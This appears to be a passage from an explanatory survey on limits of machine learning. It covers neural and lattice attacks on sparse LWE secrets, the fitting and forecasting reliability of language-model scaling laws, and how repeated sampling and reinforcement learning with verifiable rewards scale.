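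*Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026) compares Guess + Verify with Cool&Cruel in the Kyber setting with 11 nonzero unknowns. Guess + Verify solved five of six instances in at most six hours each, on one server with a 96-core processor and one GPU. Cool&Cruel had solved two of ten, taking at least 28 hours with 161 processor cores and 256 GPUs. Guess + Verify also recovered a secret with 12 nonzero unknowns.

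They also proved that Cool&Cruel is a version of a lattice attack published in 2017. SALSA's networks train on the same kind of reduced data, and Karenin and colleagues argue that the networks appear to learn that attack's central statistical test, which cryptographers can already write down without training a network.

Alfarano and colleagues say that their newer attack outperforms non-neural methods at comparable budgets, but the non-neural attack in their tables is Cool&Cruel, not Guess + Verify. Their improvement was largest on settings with many nonzero unknowns, where it is still unclear how their attack compares with the best lattice attacks.

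The lattice attacks are also more predictable than the neural attack. An attacker can work out in advance which settings should give Guess + Verify a high chance of success on a given sparse instance. Such predictions aren't always accurate. In the benchmark, the standard estimator predicted that one run of another attack would take 0.9 hours, but it took 65. For the neural attack, the nearest equivalent to these predictions is the set of curves fitted to a single secret.

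### What sparse secrets say about ordinary ones

The assumption that LWE is hard allows a tiny share of randomly drawn secrets to be easy, so breaking sparse instances doesn't contradict it. For a Kyber key generated with the smallest standard parameters, the chance that at most 11 of its 512 unknowns are nonzero is less than 1 in 10²³².

Li, Malhou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their approach couldn't yet break the standardised systems but had the potential to scale to them. Progress since then has been slowest where the modulus is small, as it is in Kyber. With 256 unknowns and a 12-bit modulus, the record for neural attacks on binary secrets rose from eight nonzero unknowns to 14. Kyber has at least 512 unknowns, most of them nonzero. Networks have recovered secrets with 60 or more nonzero unknowns, but only with moduli well above the guidelines. One of these attacks used a 41-bit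 modulus with 512 unknowns, while the guidelines set a limit of 26 bits for 1,024 unknowns.

The results matter more for designers who want to use sparse secrets. Karenin and colleagues say the benchmark instances, with 11 to 25 nonzero unknowns, don't threaten existing systems. But some recent proposals for homomorphic encryption have only 22 or 24 nonzero unknowns and rely on a large total number of unknowns for security.

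Even the choice of random number generator can make the problem easier. When Wenger, Saxena and colleagues generated the coefficients with C's standard random function, lattice reduction worked much better than it should have. For problems with 256 unknowns, 90 of them nonzero, and a 12-bit modulus, the neural attack then recovered all five secrets they tried, in about three hours each after preprocessing. It couldn't do this with a better generator. The C function's output follows a simple pattern, so the coefficients were not random in the way the hardness assumption requires.

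## Pretraining language models: regular improvement without a theorem

Cryptographers trust the learning with errors problem because partial progress on it is hard to make. Partial progress is easier with ordinary text, since a model can learn common words and simple grammar first and improve from there. *Pretraining* a language model means training a transformer to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text.

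The function class is every setting of the transformer's N weights, or parameters, and the optimiser is a form of stochastic gradient descent. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.4, while a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

### Fitting a curve to small runs

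The average loss on new text falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Developers usually describe this with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the *Chinchilla* formula after a model in their study:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other two terms make up the *reducible loss*. A/N^a is the loss due to having too small a model, and B/D^b is the loss due to having too little data.

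To fit the formula, developers train many small models with different values of N and D, record their final losses, and search for the values of E, A, a, B and b that best match those losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard search, which compares the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses and limits the influence of outliers. Because this fitting problem isn't convex, the search starts a local optimiser from thousands of points (4,500 in the original version) and keeps the best result.

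Developers can use the fitted formula to divide a computing budget between model size N and training tokens D. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens to stay within the same budget. At the best split, the ratio between the two terms of the reducible loss stays constant as the budget grows. Halving the reducible loss therefore requires halving both terms, which means increasing N by a factor of 2^(1/a) and D by a factor of 2^(1/b).

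With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.9 times as many tokens, or about 91 times as much compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 91, or about 8,300 times the original compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit using data reconstructed from the original plots. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that the published numbers were rounded too heavily. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. With the new exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, a halving takes about 47 times the compute instead of 91 times, a change that came from a more careful fit and no new training runs.

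*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) traces similar curves from work by Cortes and colleagues in 1993 through studies by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Kaplan's team recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing model size and data at about the same rate. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement by changing whether the parameter count N includes the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

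### How well the forecasts hold up

A good test requires a forecast fixed in advance. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a 2026 description of one model in the openly published Delphi series, reports such a test. The team registered a forecast of the final loss before training its largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 300 times less compute than the training run.

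A small percentage error in a loss forecast can correspond to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is irreducible. If the forecast is 2.0 and the floor E is 1.8, the replication's exponents imply that a developer whose actual loss is 0.2% above the forecast needs about 12% more compute to reach it. If the loss is 5% above the forecast, the developer needs more than nine times as much compute.

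Other tests have produced errors of that size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to five published collections of language model runs, leaving out roughly the tenth of each collection that used the most compute. *Skaling* (2026) tested the formula well beyond the fitted range, using either a full grid of model and dataset sizes or a sparser, L-shaped selection.

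| Test of the Chinchilla formula | Typical error in the loss |
|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu, five collections | 2.2% to 9.8% |
| *Skaling*, full grids | 2.5% and 5.2% |
| *Skaling*, sparse selections | 9.8% and 14.6% |

In *Skaling*, the formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the loss on the full grids, so a close fit didn't ensure an accurate forecast. A different formula reduced the error from 9.8% to 1.6% on one of the sparse selections, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the full version of the same grid.

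Two curves that fit the same data well can lead to different forecasts. Suppose x is the amount of compute, and the two fitted loss curves are 1.5 + 1.5/x^0.1 and 1.8 + 1.2/x^0.13. As x goes from 1 to 100, they never differ by more than about 0.5%. But the first curve reaches a loss of 1.8 when x is nearly 10 million, while the second never does.

Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for such disagreements in four real collections of runs. For each, they took the fit found by a standard search, found others that matched the data at least as well, and extended them all to 300 times the largest training run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Poor optimisation caused part of this gap, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. But on artificial data,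 two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

One of the four collections, from Held and colleagues, is apparently the Delphi series. The successful forecast shows that a scaling law can extrapolate accurately over a factor of 300, but not that the small runs alone determined the prediction, because other curves fitted them about equally well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also wrote a program that measures this uncertainty by dividing the possible parameter values into boxes. They rewrote the formula so that increasing any parameter never lowers a prediction for the training runs, which means that two opposite corners of a box limit every prediction inside it. If every fit within those limits would be worse than one already found, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and checks the pieces. The program can then prove that a fit is nearly optimal and calculate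 the range of forecasts from all fits that are about as good. This guarantee assumes that the larger model will still follow the formula.

The choice of small runs matters too. Many developers use the same number of tokens per parameter in every run, so that D = kN. If the two exponents were equal, the reducible loss would then be

A/N^a + B/(kN)^a = (A + B/k^a)/N^a.

The runs would determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains when the exponents are only nearly equal, as they are in the replication. A developer could then forecast the loss well at the usual ratio but badly for a small model trained on much more text. Many companies prefer such models because they are cheaper to run.

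Some findings from these fits are robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and found that its advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens still held. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to different conclusions. It also found that many papers omit details needed to check their results, and it reports that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

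### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new, so it predicts the same result whether a model reads the same text ten times or reads ten times as much text. It also implies that, for a fixed dataset, a larger model is always better.

Bryant and Liu propose a formula that separates D, the number of different examples, from T, the total number seen including repeats:

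L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first two parts of h shrink as the model grows and trains for longer. The last part represents overfitting, which increases with model size and falls only with more unique data. A fixed dataset therefore has a best model size, beyond which the loss rises even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu observed this when training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. With 60,000 images, the best size was about 250,000 parameters.

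Their formula predicted unseen runs better than the best competing formula in 16 of 18 comparisons, usually with an error about a third smaller. However, the fitted numbers depend on the whole training recipe, including any regularisation. A recipe that controls overfitting better could change the best model size or make it irrelevant in practice.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

We would trust a curve that has held so far more if we knew why it held. The traditional explanation starts with the data. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats text as a long list of independent patterns, ordered from very common to very rare. The kth pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, where α is greater than 1. A model learns the common patterns first, and its reducible loss is the total frequency of the patterns it hasn't learned yet.

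Suppose α = 1.5. The total frequency of the patterns beyond position k is then roughly proportional to 1/√k, so halving the loss requires learning four times as many patterns. A pattern four times further down the list is 4^1.5 = 8 times as rare, so the model needs eight times as much text to encounter it. This gives a data exponent of 1/3, close to the measured ones. But this match isn't strong evidence for the theory, because choosing α suitably can produce any exponent between 0 and 1.

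The theory also makes the strong assumption that, during training, learning one pattern barely interferes with learning another and the loss slopes downhill for every pattern the model hasn't mastered. A sparse parity can violate the second part, because the loss can be almost flat while the model is still guessing. If the data contained many such problems of varying difficulty, the average loss might still fall smoothly, even though the loss on each one showed a long plateau.

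Barkeshli and colleagues found that power laws don't require such a list. They built a random network of 8,192 points and about 50,000 links and generated sequences by following random links from point to point. Neither the network nor the sequences contain a power law. When they trained small transformers to predict the next point, the reducible loss still fell approximately as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the results far better than an exponential.

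An ordinary program can solve this problem by counting how often each point follows each other point. The program's reducible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/D, so halving it takes twice as much data. With the transformer's exponent of 0.75, halving the loss takes about 2.5 times as much. An inefficient method can therefore still follow a regular scaling law, so the curve alone doesn't show that the problem requires that much data.

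Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from the design of transformers and their training. Their explanation has three parts:

- *Training time.* Transformers use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. As the correct probabilities become more concentrated on a few tokens, the slope of the loss shrinks, so this part of the loss falls only as the cube root of training time. If every token is new, the amount of data grows with training time, which gives a data exponent of 1/3.
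- *Width.* A transformer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. This part of the loss is inversely proportional to the width.
- *Depth.* The layers make similar small corrections, and combining them averages out their errors. This part is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

The number of parameters grows with the depth times the square of the width. If width and depth grow together, doubling both halves their share of the loss and takes eight times as many parameters. Halving the remaining share takes eight times as many tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. That factor lies between the 91 and 47 from the two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data. Different data or designs would change A and B but not the exponents.

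Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. Some of Barkeshli and colleagues' results seem to conflict with it. When they trained small transformers on increasingly simplified versions of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5 instead of 1/3. But these transformers had only two layers, and Liu and Gore's argument concerns large, well-trained models.

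The two views also have different implications for the supply of text. Liu and Gore suggest that the number of training steps, rather than the amount of unique text, may limit models, so reusing good data could keep reducing the loss. In Bryant and Liu's formula, extra steps don't reduce the overfitting term.

### What theory can guarantee

None of these explanations yet provides an advance guarantee. Each derives the shape of the curve from assumptions about the data or the training process that nobody can verify for a new model before training it. Even if the exponents were known for certain, developers would still have to measure E, A and B by training smaller models.

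The lower bounds from the earlier sections don't contradict the scaling laws, because the two apply to different parts of the problem. If some of the training text were encrypted with a secure cipher, the loss on it would be included in the developer's fitted floor E, and the loss on the rest of the text could keep falling. E may therefore include patterns that the method can't find at any practical size, as well as the true randomness of the text.

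Theorists don't yet know how much such bounds matter in practice. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how computational barriers appear in modern learning systems. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) points out that deep learning often succeeds even when the conditions for known training guarantees aren't met.

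There has been more progress on whether a trained language model performs about as well on new text as on its training data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a bound on this gap that depends on three quantities:

- the number of parameters per training token, which stays roughly constant as developers scale up in the recommended way
- how much the loss varies from token to token, which falls as models grow
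- how much performance a model loses when its weights are stored with fewer digits, which also falls as models grow

The bound therefore becomes tighter for larger models, unlike the classical bounds that failed on CIFAR-10. The ratio of parameters to data helps explain the difference. The Inception network had 33 parameters per training image, while a language model trained with the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has 0.05 parameters per token. If each parameter takes four bits, the model can store only 0.2 bits per training token, so it can't simply memorise its training text.

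This result limits the gap between the training loss and the loss on new text. It doesn't guarantee that the optimiser will reach a low training loss. The last two quantities also depend on the trained model, so a developer has to measure them after training or forecast them from smaller models.

### From lower loss to useful abilities

People care more about what a model can do than about its average loss, but its abilities are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss. They found that a linear law fit closely, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A different curve might still predict the other 61%, but a developer would have to know which curve to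 use before seeing the large model's results.

One reason is that many tests give no credit for partial progress. Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves about 0.1% of problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Accuracy on each step can improve steadily while the test score stays near zero and then rises quickly.

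The Delphi models show this pattern. Marin reports that below about 10²¹ training operations, the models score near chance on standard tests, although the probabilities they assign to the correct answers improve smoothly. The team therefore forecasts test scores by first predicting these probabilities from compute, then converting them into scores with a curve fitted to other groups' models. The conversion works only if some existing models already perform well on the test, so it would help little in predicting an ability that no model has yet shown.

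Better measures don't remove every surprise. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews cases in which performance on a task fell as models got larger, or fell and then rose. It also describes a more encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have similar abilities if their pretraining data are the same, even when their size, design or training settings differ. A developer who changes the mixture of text between the small runs and the large one can't rely on this finding.

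### Compute, theory and better algorithms

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examines whether deep learning needs as much compute as theory predicts. It first estimates the minimum compute needed to reduce error. Statistical error typically shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. If the network must have more parameters than examples, it has to grow four times larger too. Training compute depends on the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it rises by a factor of at least 16, or 2⁴.

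They then collected results from 1,058 papers. For image classification on ImageNet, the observed exponent was closer to 9, so halving the error rate took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 130 to 15,000 times. The exponent was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, translation and recognising names in text.

This comparison suggests that better methods could save a lot of compute, but the theoretical figure is not a computational lower bound like those in the earlier sections. Thompson and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It applies to networks with more parameters than examples, while language models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters. The observed figure comes from comparing different models in different papers, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet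 performance.

The paper's forecasts also depend heavily on the chosen curve. In 2020 the best ImageNet error rate in its data was 11.5%. If error followed a power law, reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much compute. If it followed an exponential curve, which fitted the past results about equally well, reaching 5% would take about 10 trillion times as much.

Thompson and colleagues used a small simulation to show how prior knowledge can reduce the data a model needs. Only 10 of 1,000 possible inputs affected the answer. A model restricted to those 10 needed 15 examples, while one that fitted all 1,000 needed 1,500 to do as well. Adding a preference for solutions with few nonzero weights cut the second model's requirement to 175 examples, but reduced the computation much less.

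Better algorithms can therefore substitute for some extra compute. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their ImageNet analysis, they found that three years of algorithmic progress reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better algorithms alone would halve the error rate in about eight years. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute used by leading AI systems grew about tenfold every year, so most of the increase in effective computing power came from using more hardware for longer.

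The effects of more compute and better algorithms are difficult to separate completely. Thompson and colleagues note that their estimate may not apply to the best models of the day and that finding better algorithms may require more compute. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe also can't predict what a better recipe will achieve.

How much compute an algorithm saves at larger scales depends on whether it changes the scaling exponent. If Liu and Gore are right that most improvements leave the exponents alone, a method that saves 90% of the compute for a small model will save about 90% for a large one, but halving the reducible loss again will still take 64 times as much compute. Raising the compute exponent from 1/6 to 1/5 would reduce that factor to 32, and the savings would grow with each further halving.

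## Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts: when extra search pays

A pretrained model that solves a maths problem once in a thousand attempts can still be useful if a computer can recognise the right answer. Developers can spend more compute on such a model by letting it make more attempts, or reason for longer, when someone asks it a question. They can also train it further with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely.

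### More attempts at the same problem

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.001, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. If p = 2^−40, about one in a trillion, that chance falls to about one in a billion, and reaching an even chance would take about 760 billion attempts.

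Levin's universal search gives each 40-bit program about the same tiny share of the running time, but training a model can give the right answer a much larger share.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. These are some of their results, from models that are now old:

| Model and task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
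|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, maths problems | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software bugs | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

At the time, the best single-attempt system solved 43% of the software bugs. Several attempts with a weak model could also be cheaper than one attempt with a strong model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

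The chance of being solved must vary widely from bug to bug, because 250 attempts at each bug solved only 56% of them. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance per attempt, 27 attempts each would have solved 99%. This variation can explain why coverage often rose by a similar amount each time Brown and colleagues multiplied the number of attempts by ten. If a test had equal numbers of problems with chances of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts would bring roughly one more group within reach, until no groups were left.

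Brown and colleagues fitted a curve relating coverage to the number of attempts, which a developer could use to forecast the effect of making more. They found the curve less exact than the scaling laws for pretraining, and it fitted poorly on one set of formal proofs.

Later work found a limit to what repeated attempts can achieve on harder problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 100 runs, including 32 by GPT-5 and others by models of its generation, on a set of very difficult maths problems. Epoch estimated that the share solved by at least one run would probably level off below 70%. Another hundred runs of GPT-5 would not have solved many more problems.

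### Finding the correct attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct attempt to use it. A computer can check code by running it on test cases, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Ordinary maths answers have no such checker, so Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes. One chooses the most frequent answer, and the other chooses the answer that a trained *reward model* scores highest.

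Neither substitute worked well with many attempts. Increasing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage on the maths problems from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the better substitute. Voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears once among thousands of wrong ones.

A fairly accurate checker may not be enough either, because checkers have to be more reliable when correct answers are rarer. Suppose p = 0.001, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct, and more attempts don't change this proportion. If the checker accepts just one wrong answer in a million, 99.9% of the accepted answers are correct.

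### Training on successful attempts

Reinforcement learning can use the same checkers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts a problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. A common method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the correct ones get a score of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. The optimiser then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and the tokens in attempts with negative scores less likely.

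If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A group of 16 includes a correct attempt only about 1.6% of the time when p = 0.001, and almost never when p = 2^−40. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with the same difficulty as repeated sampling. Its advantage is that each success can raise p for later attempts, including those at similar problems.

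Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this kind of training. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems for testing and fitted the average success rate on them with this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

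C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is its ceiling. M is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B controls how quickly the curve rises. If B = 2, training achieves 80% of the gain at twice M and 94% at four times M, so compute beyond that adds little.

For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results for the next 50,000. A forecast for a larger model, extrapolating from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, was also accurate. In three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

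These forecasts extrapolate much less far than the best ones for pretraining. The largest run was only twice as long as the part used for the fit, while Marin's forecast for its Delphi model extrapolated by a factor of 300. The curve also applies only to a fixed model, dataset and training recipe, and some recipes became unstable before reaching a large scale. It forecasts success on new problems of the kind used in training. Khatri and colleagues found that performance on other tests often improved too, but the curve doesn't predict by how much.

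Changing the training recipe can move the ceiling, so it is not a fixed limit on what the model can learn. In one experiment, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it, although they slowed early progress. A developer who compared recipes only on short runs might therefore choose one with a lower ceiling. A bigger base model helped even more, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

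*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with one in which the success rate rises by the same amount whenever compute doubles. Both explained more than 99% of the variation in the runs on average. Both reliably forecast maths results at up to twice the compute, but they were less reliable for coding and planning. The two curves must eventually diverge, since one levels off and the other rises past 100%. A good fit to the early part of a run therefore doesn't show where the ceiling is, or even that training is close to one.

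Developers also have to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than its predecessor, even though it was more capable. Epoch attributed this to extra reinforcement learning bringing larger gains at the time than extra pretraining. OpenAI had limited time to scale up the new methods, which was easier with a smaller model. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because the gains from reinforcement learning would shrink as companies spent more on it.

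### When the base model almost never succeeds

A better search method might find good answers that the pretrained model, or *base model*, almost never produces. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit on how much such a method can help.

The *coverage coefficient* describes the base model's starting point. It is the largest value, across all possible answers, of the probability that the ideal trained model gives an answer divided by the probability that the base model gives it. If the ideal model gives a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in a billion attempts, the coefficient is at least 500 million. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one.

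In their setting, the learner can draw answers from the base model or from any other model in the class, and can ask for the reward of any answer it has drawn. Foster and colleagues proved that, on the hardest problems, a learner must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of answers at least proportional to the smallest of these:

- e^(β²d/2), where d is the number of features that describe each answer and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model
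- e^(1/(2β))
- the coverage coefficient

With β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, the first two are both about 72 billion. If the coverage coefficient is a billion, the learner needs on the order of a billion draws.

In the proof, only one answer earns a high reward. The learner can either guess settings of the d weights until it finds a model that favours this answer, which takes time exponential in d, or keep drawing from the base model until the answer appears. As with the bounds on statistical queries, the proof relies on no unproved assumptions, because it counts draws from the model instead of all possible calculations.

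The theorem covers only models in which training adjusts the equivalent of a network's last layer. It also assumes that the learner can find out an answer's features only by drawing that answer. Someone who gets the proof from a textbook or a stronger model can avoid the search.

A better method can still reduce the number of answers that need checking, which matters when each check requires an expert or an expensive experiment. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that draws many answers but, in its first phase, collects rewards only when the answers differ enough from earlier ones. The number of draws grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, but the number of rewards needed doesn't depend on it. With a simpler method they discuss, the number of rewards needed can also grow with the coefficient.

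Their algorithm is *improper* because it uses extra compute at answer time to sample from distributions that no single model in the class represents. They also proved that proper methods, which explore only with models from the class, can't both use rewards efficiently and run in polynomial time, even if the base model has good coverage.

Searching step by step can make the problem much easier. Suppose a solution consists of 40 choices, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then produces the whole solution with probability 2^−40. But if the learner could check each choice before moving on, it would need about 80 tries on average. Foster and colleagues proved that a step-by-step method can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers, under an extra assumption about the ideal model. Intermediate results helped with sparse parity for a similar reason.

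Sometimes a learner doesn't need feedback on each step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a result by Jia and colleagues that, in some settings, learning from final rewards is harder than learning from intermediate rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the answer.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started much of the recent debate by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, which Brown and colleagues call coverage.

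The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the maths benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues found similar results in coding and in reasoning about images.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while making it much less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to 0.01%. The average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 3% to about 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves about 96% of such problems on average, and the trained model only about 51%.

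Some correct answers in maths could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions. The base model solved 25 of these and produced at least one valid argument for 24. They also found that the trained models' reasoning was already fairly likely under the base models. They concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new solutions. This makes sense because the stronger model supplies successful reasoning that the weaker one might never have found on its own.

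The experiments used particular models and training recipes, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training or better exploration might change the result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a study that reported new strategies in a small model after about 16,000 GPU-hours of training.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability, so in principle the base model can already produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they limit k to practical numbers. If training raises p from 2^−40 to 0.5, the base model could already produce the correct answer, but a practical number of samples would have been very unlikely to include it.

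*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this can happen when a model improves at simple steps and then combines them. In the earlier example with 40 choices, training on shorter problems could raise the success rate on each choice from 50% to 99%, which would raise the chance of getting the whole solution right from 2^−40 to about 67%. The base model could already make each choice correctly, but the whole solution is new in practice because the base model would almost never have produced it.

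Other replies looked at individual problems instead of averages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts before training. The model learned to solve some of them, but as training continued, it failed on more and more problems it could previously solve. The average can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. When the researchers limited updates to the group of problems with the lowest success rate, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training can extend reasoning beyond the base model's abilities if developers choose the sequence of problems well.

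Studies of the networks' internals have also reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that became noticeably active only later in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final output probabilities without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings can both be true, since they concern different features. Neither directly shows whether a model can solve problems it previously could not.

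*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of training depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's abilities. If the model already succeeds fairly often, training mainly makes success more reliable. Near the limit, it may produce new behaviour. This conclusion fits the results better than the claim that RLVR always or never adds abilities. It also agrees with Foster and colleagues' theorem, since a learner can sometimes build on rare successes but can't learn from successes that never occur.

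### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Making another independent attempt can't remove a correct answer from the answers already generated, but reasoning for longer within one attempt can change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which several models did worse as their reasoning got longer. In one, the model must say how many fruits a person has if they have an apple and an orange, but the question also includes an irrelevant statement about probability. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant statement as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were better at ignoring it but more likely to apply a familiar solution to a problem that only looked similar.

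In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. At first they relied on hours of study, but with longer reasoning they gave more weight to less useful facts. Showing the models a few worked examples largely fixed this.

The researchers built these tasks to expose such failures and tested models from 2025 on them, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. Soares's advice to leave extra computing power unused would help only if a developer knew, or could learn from tests, which questions need less reasoning.

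### Open maths problems at $300 each

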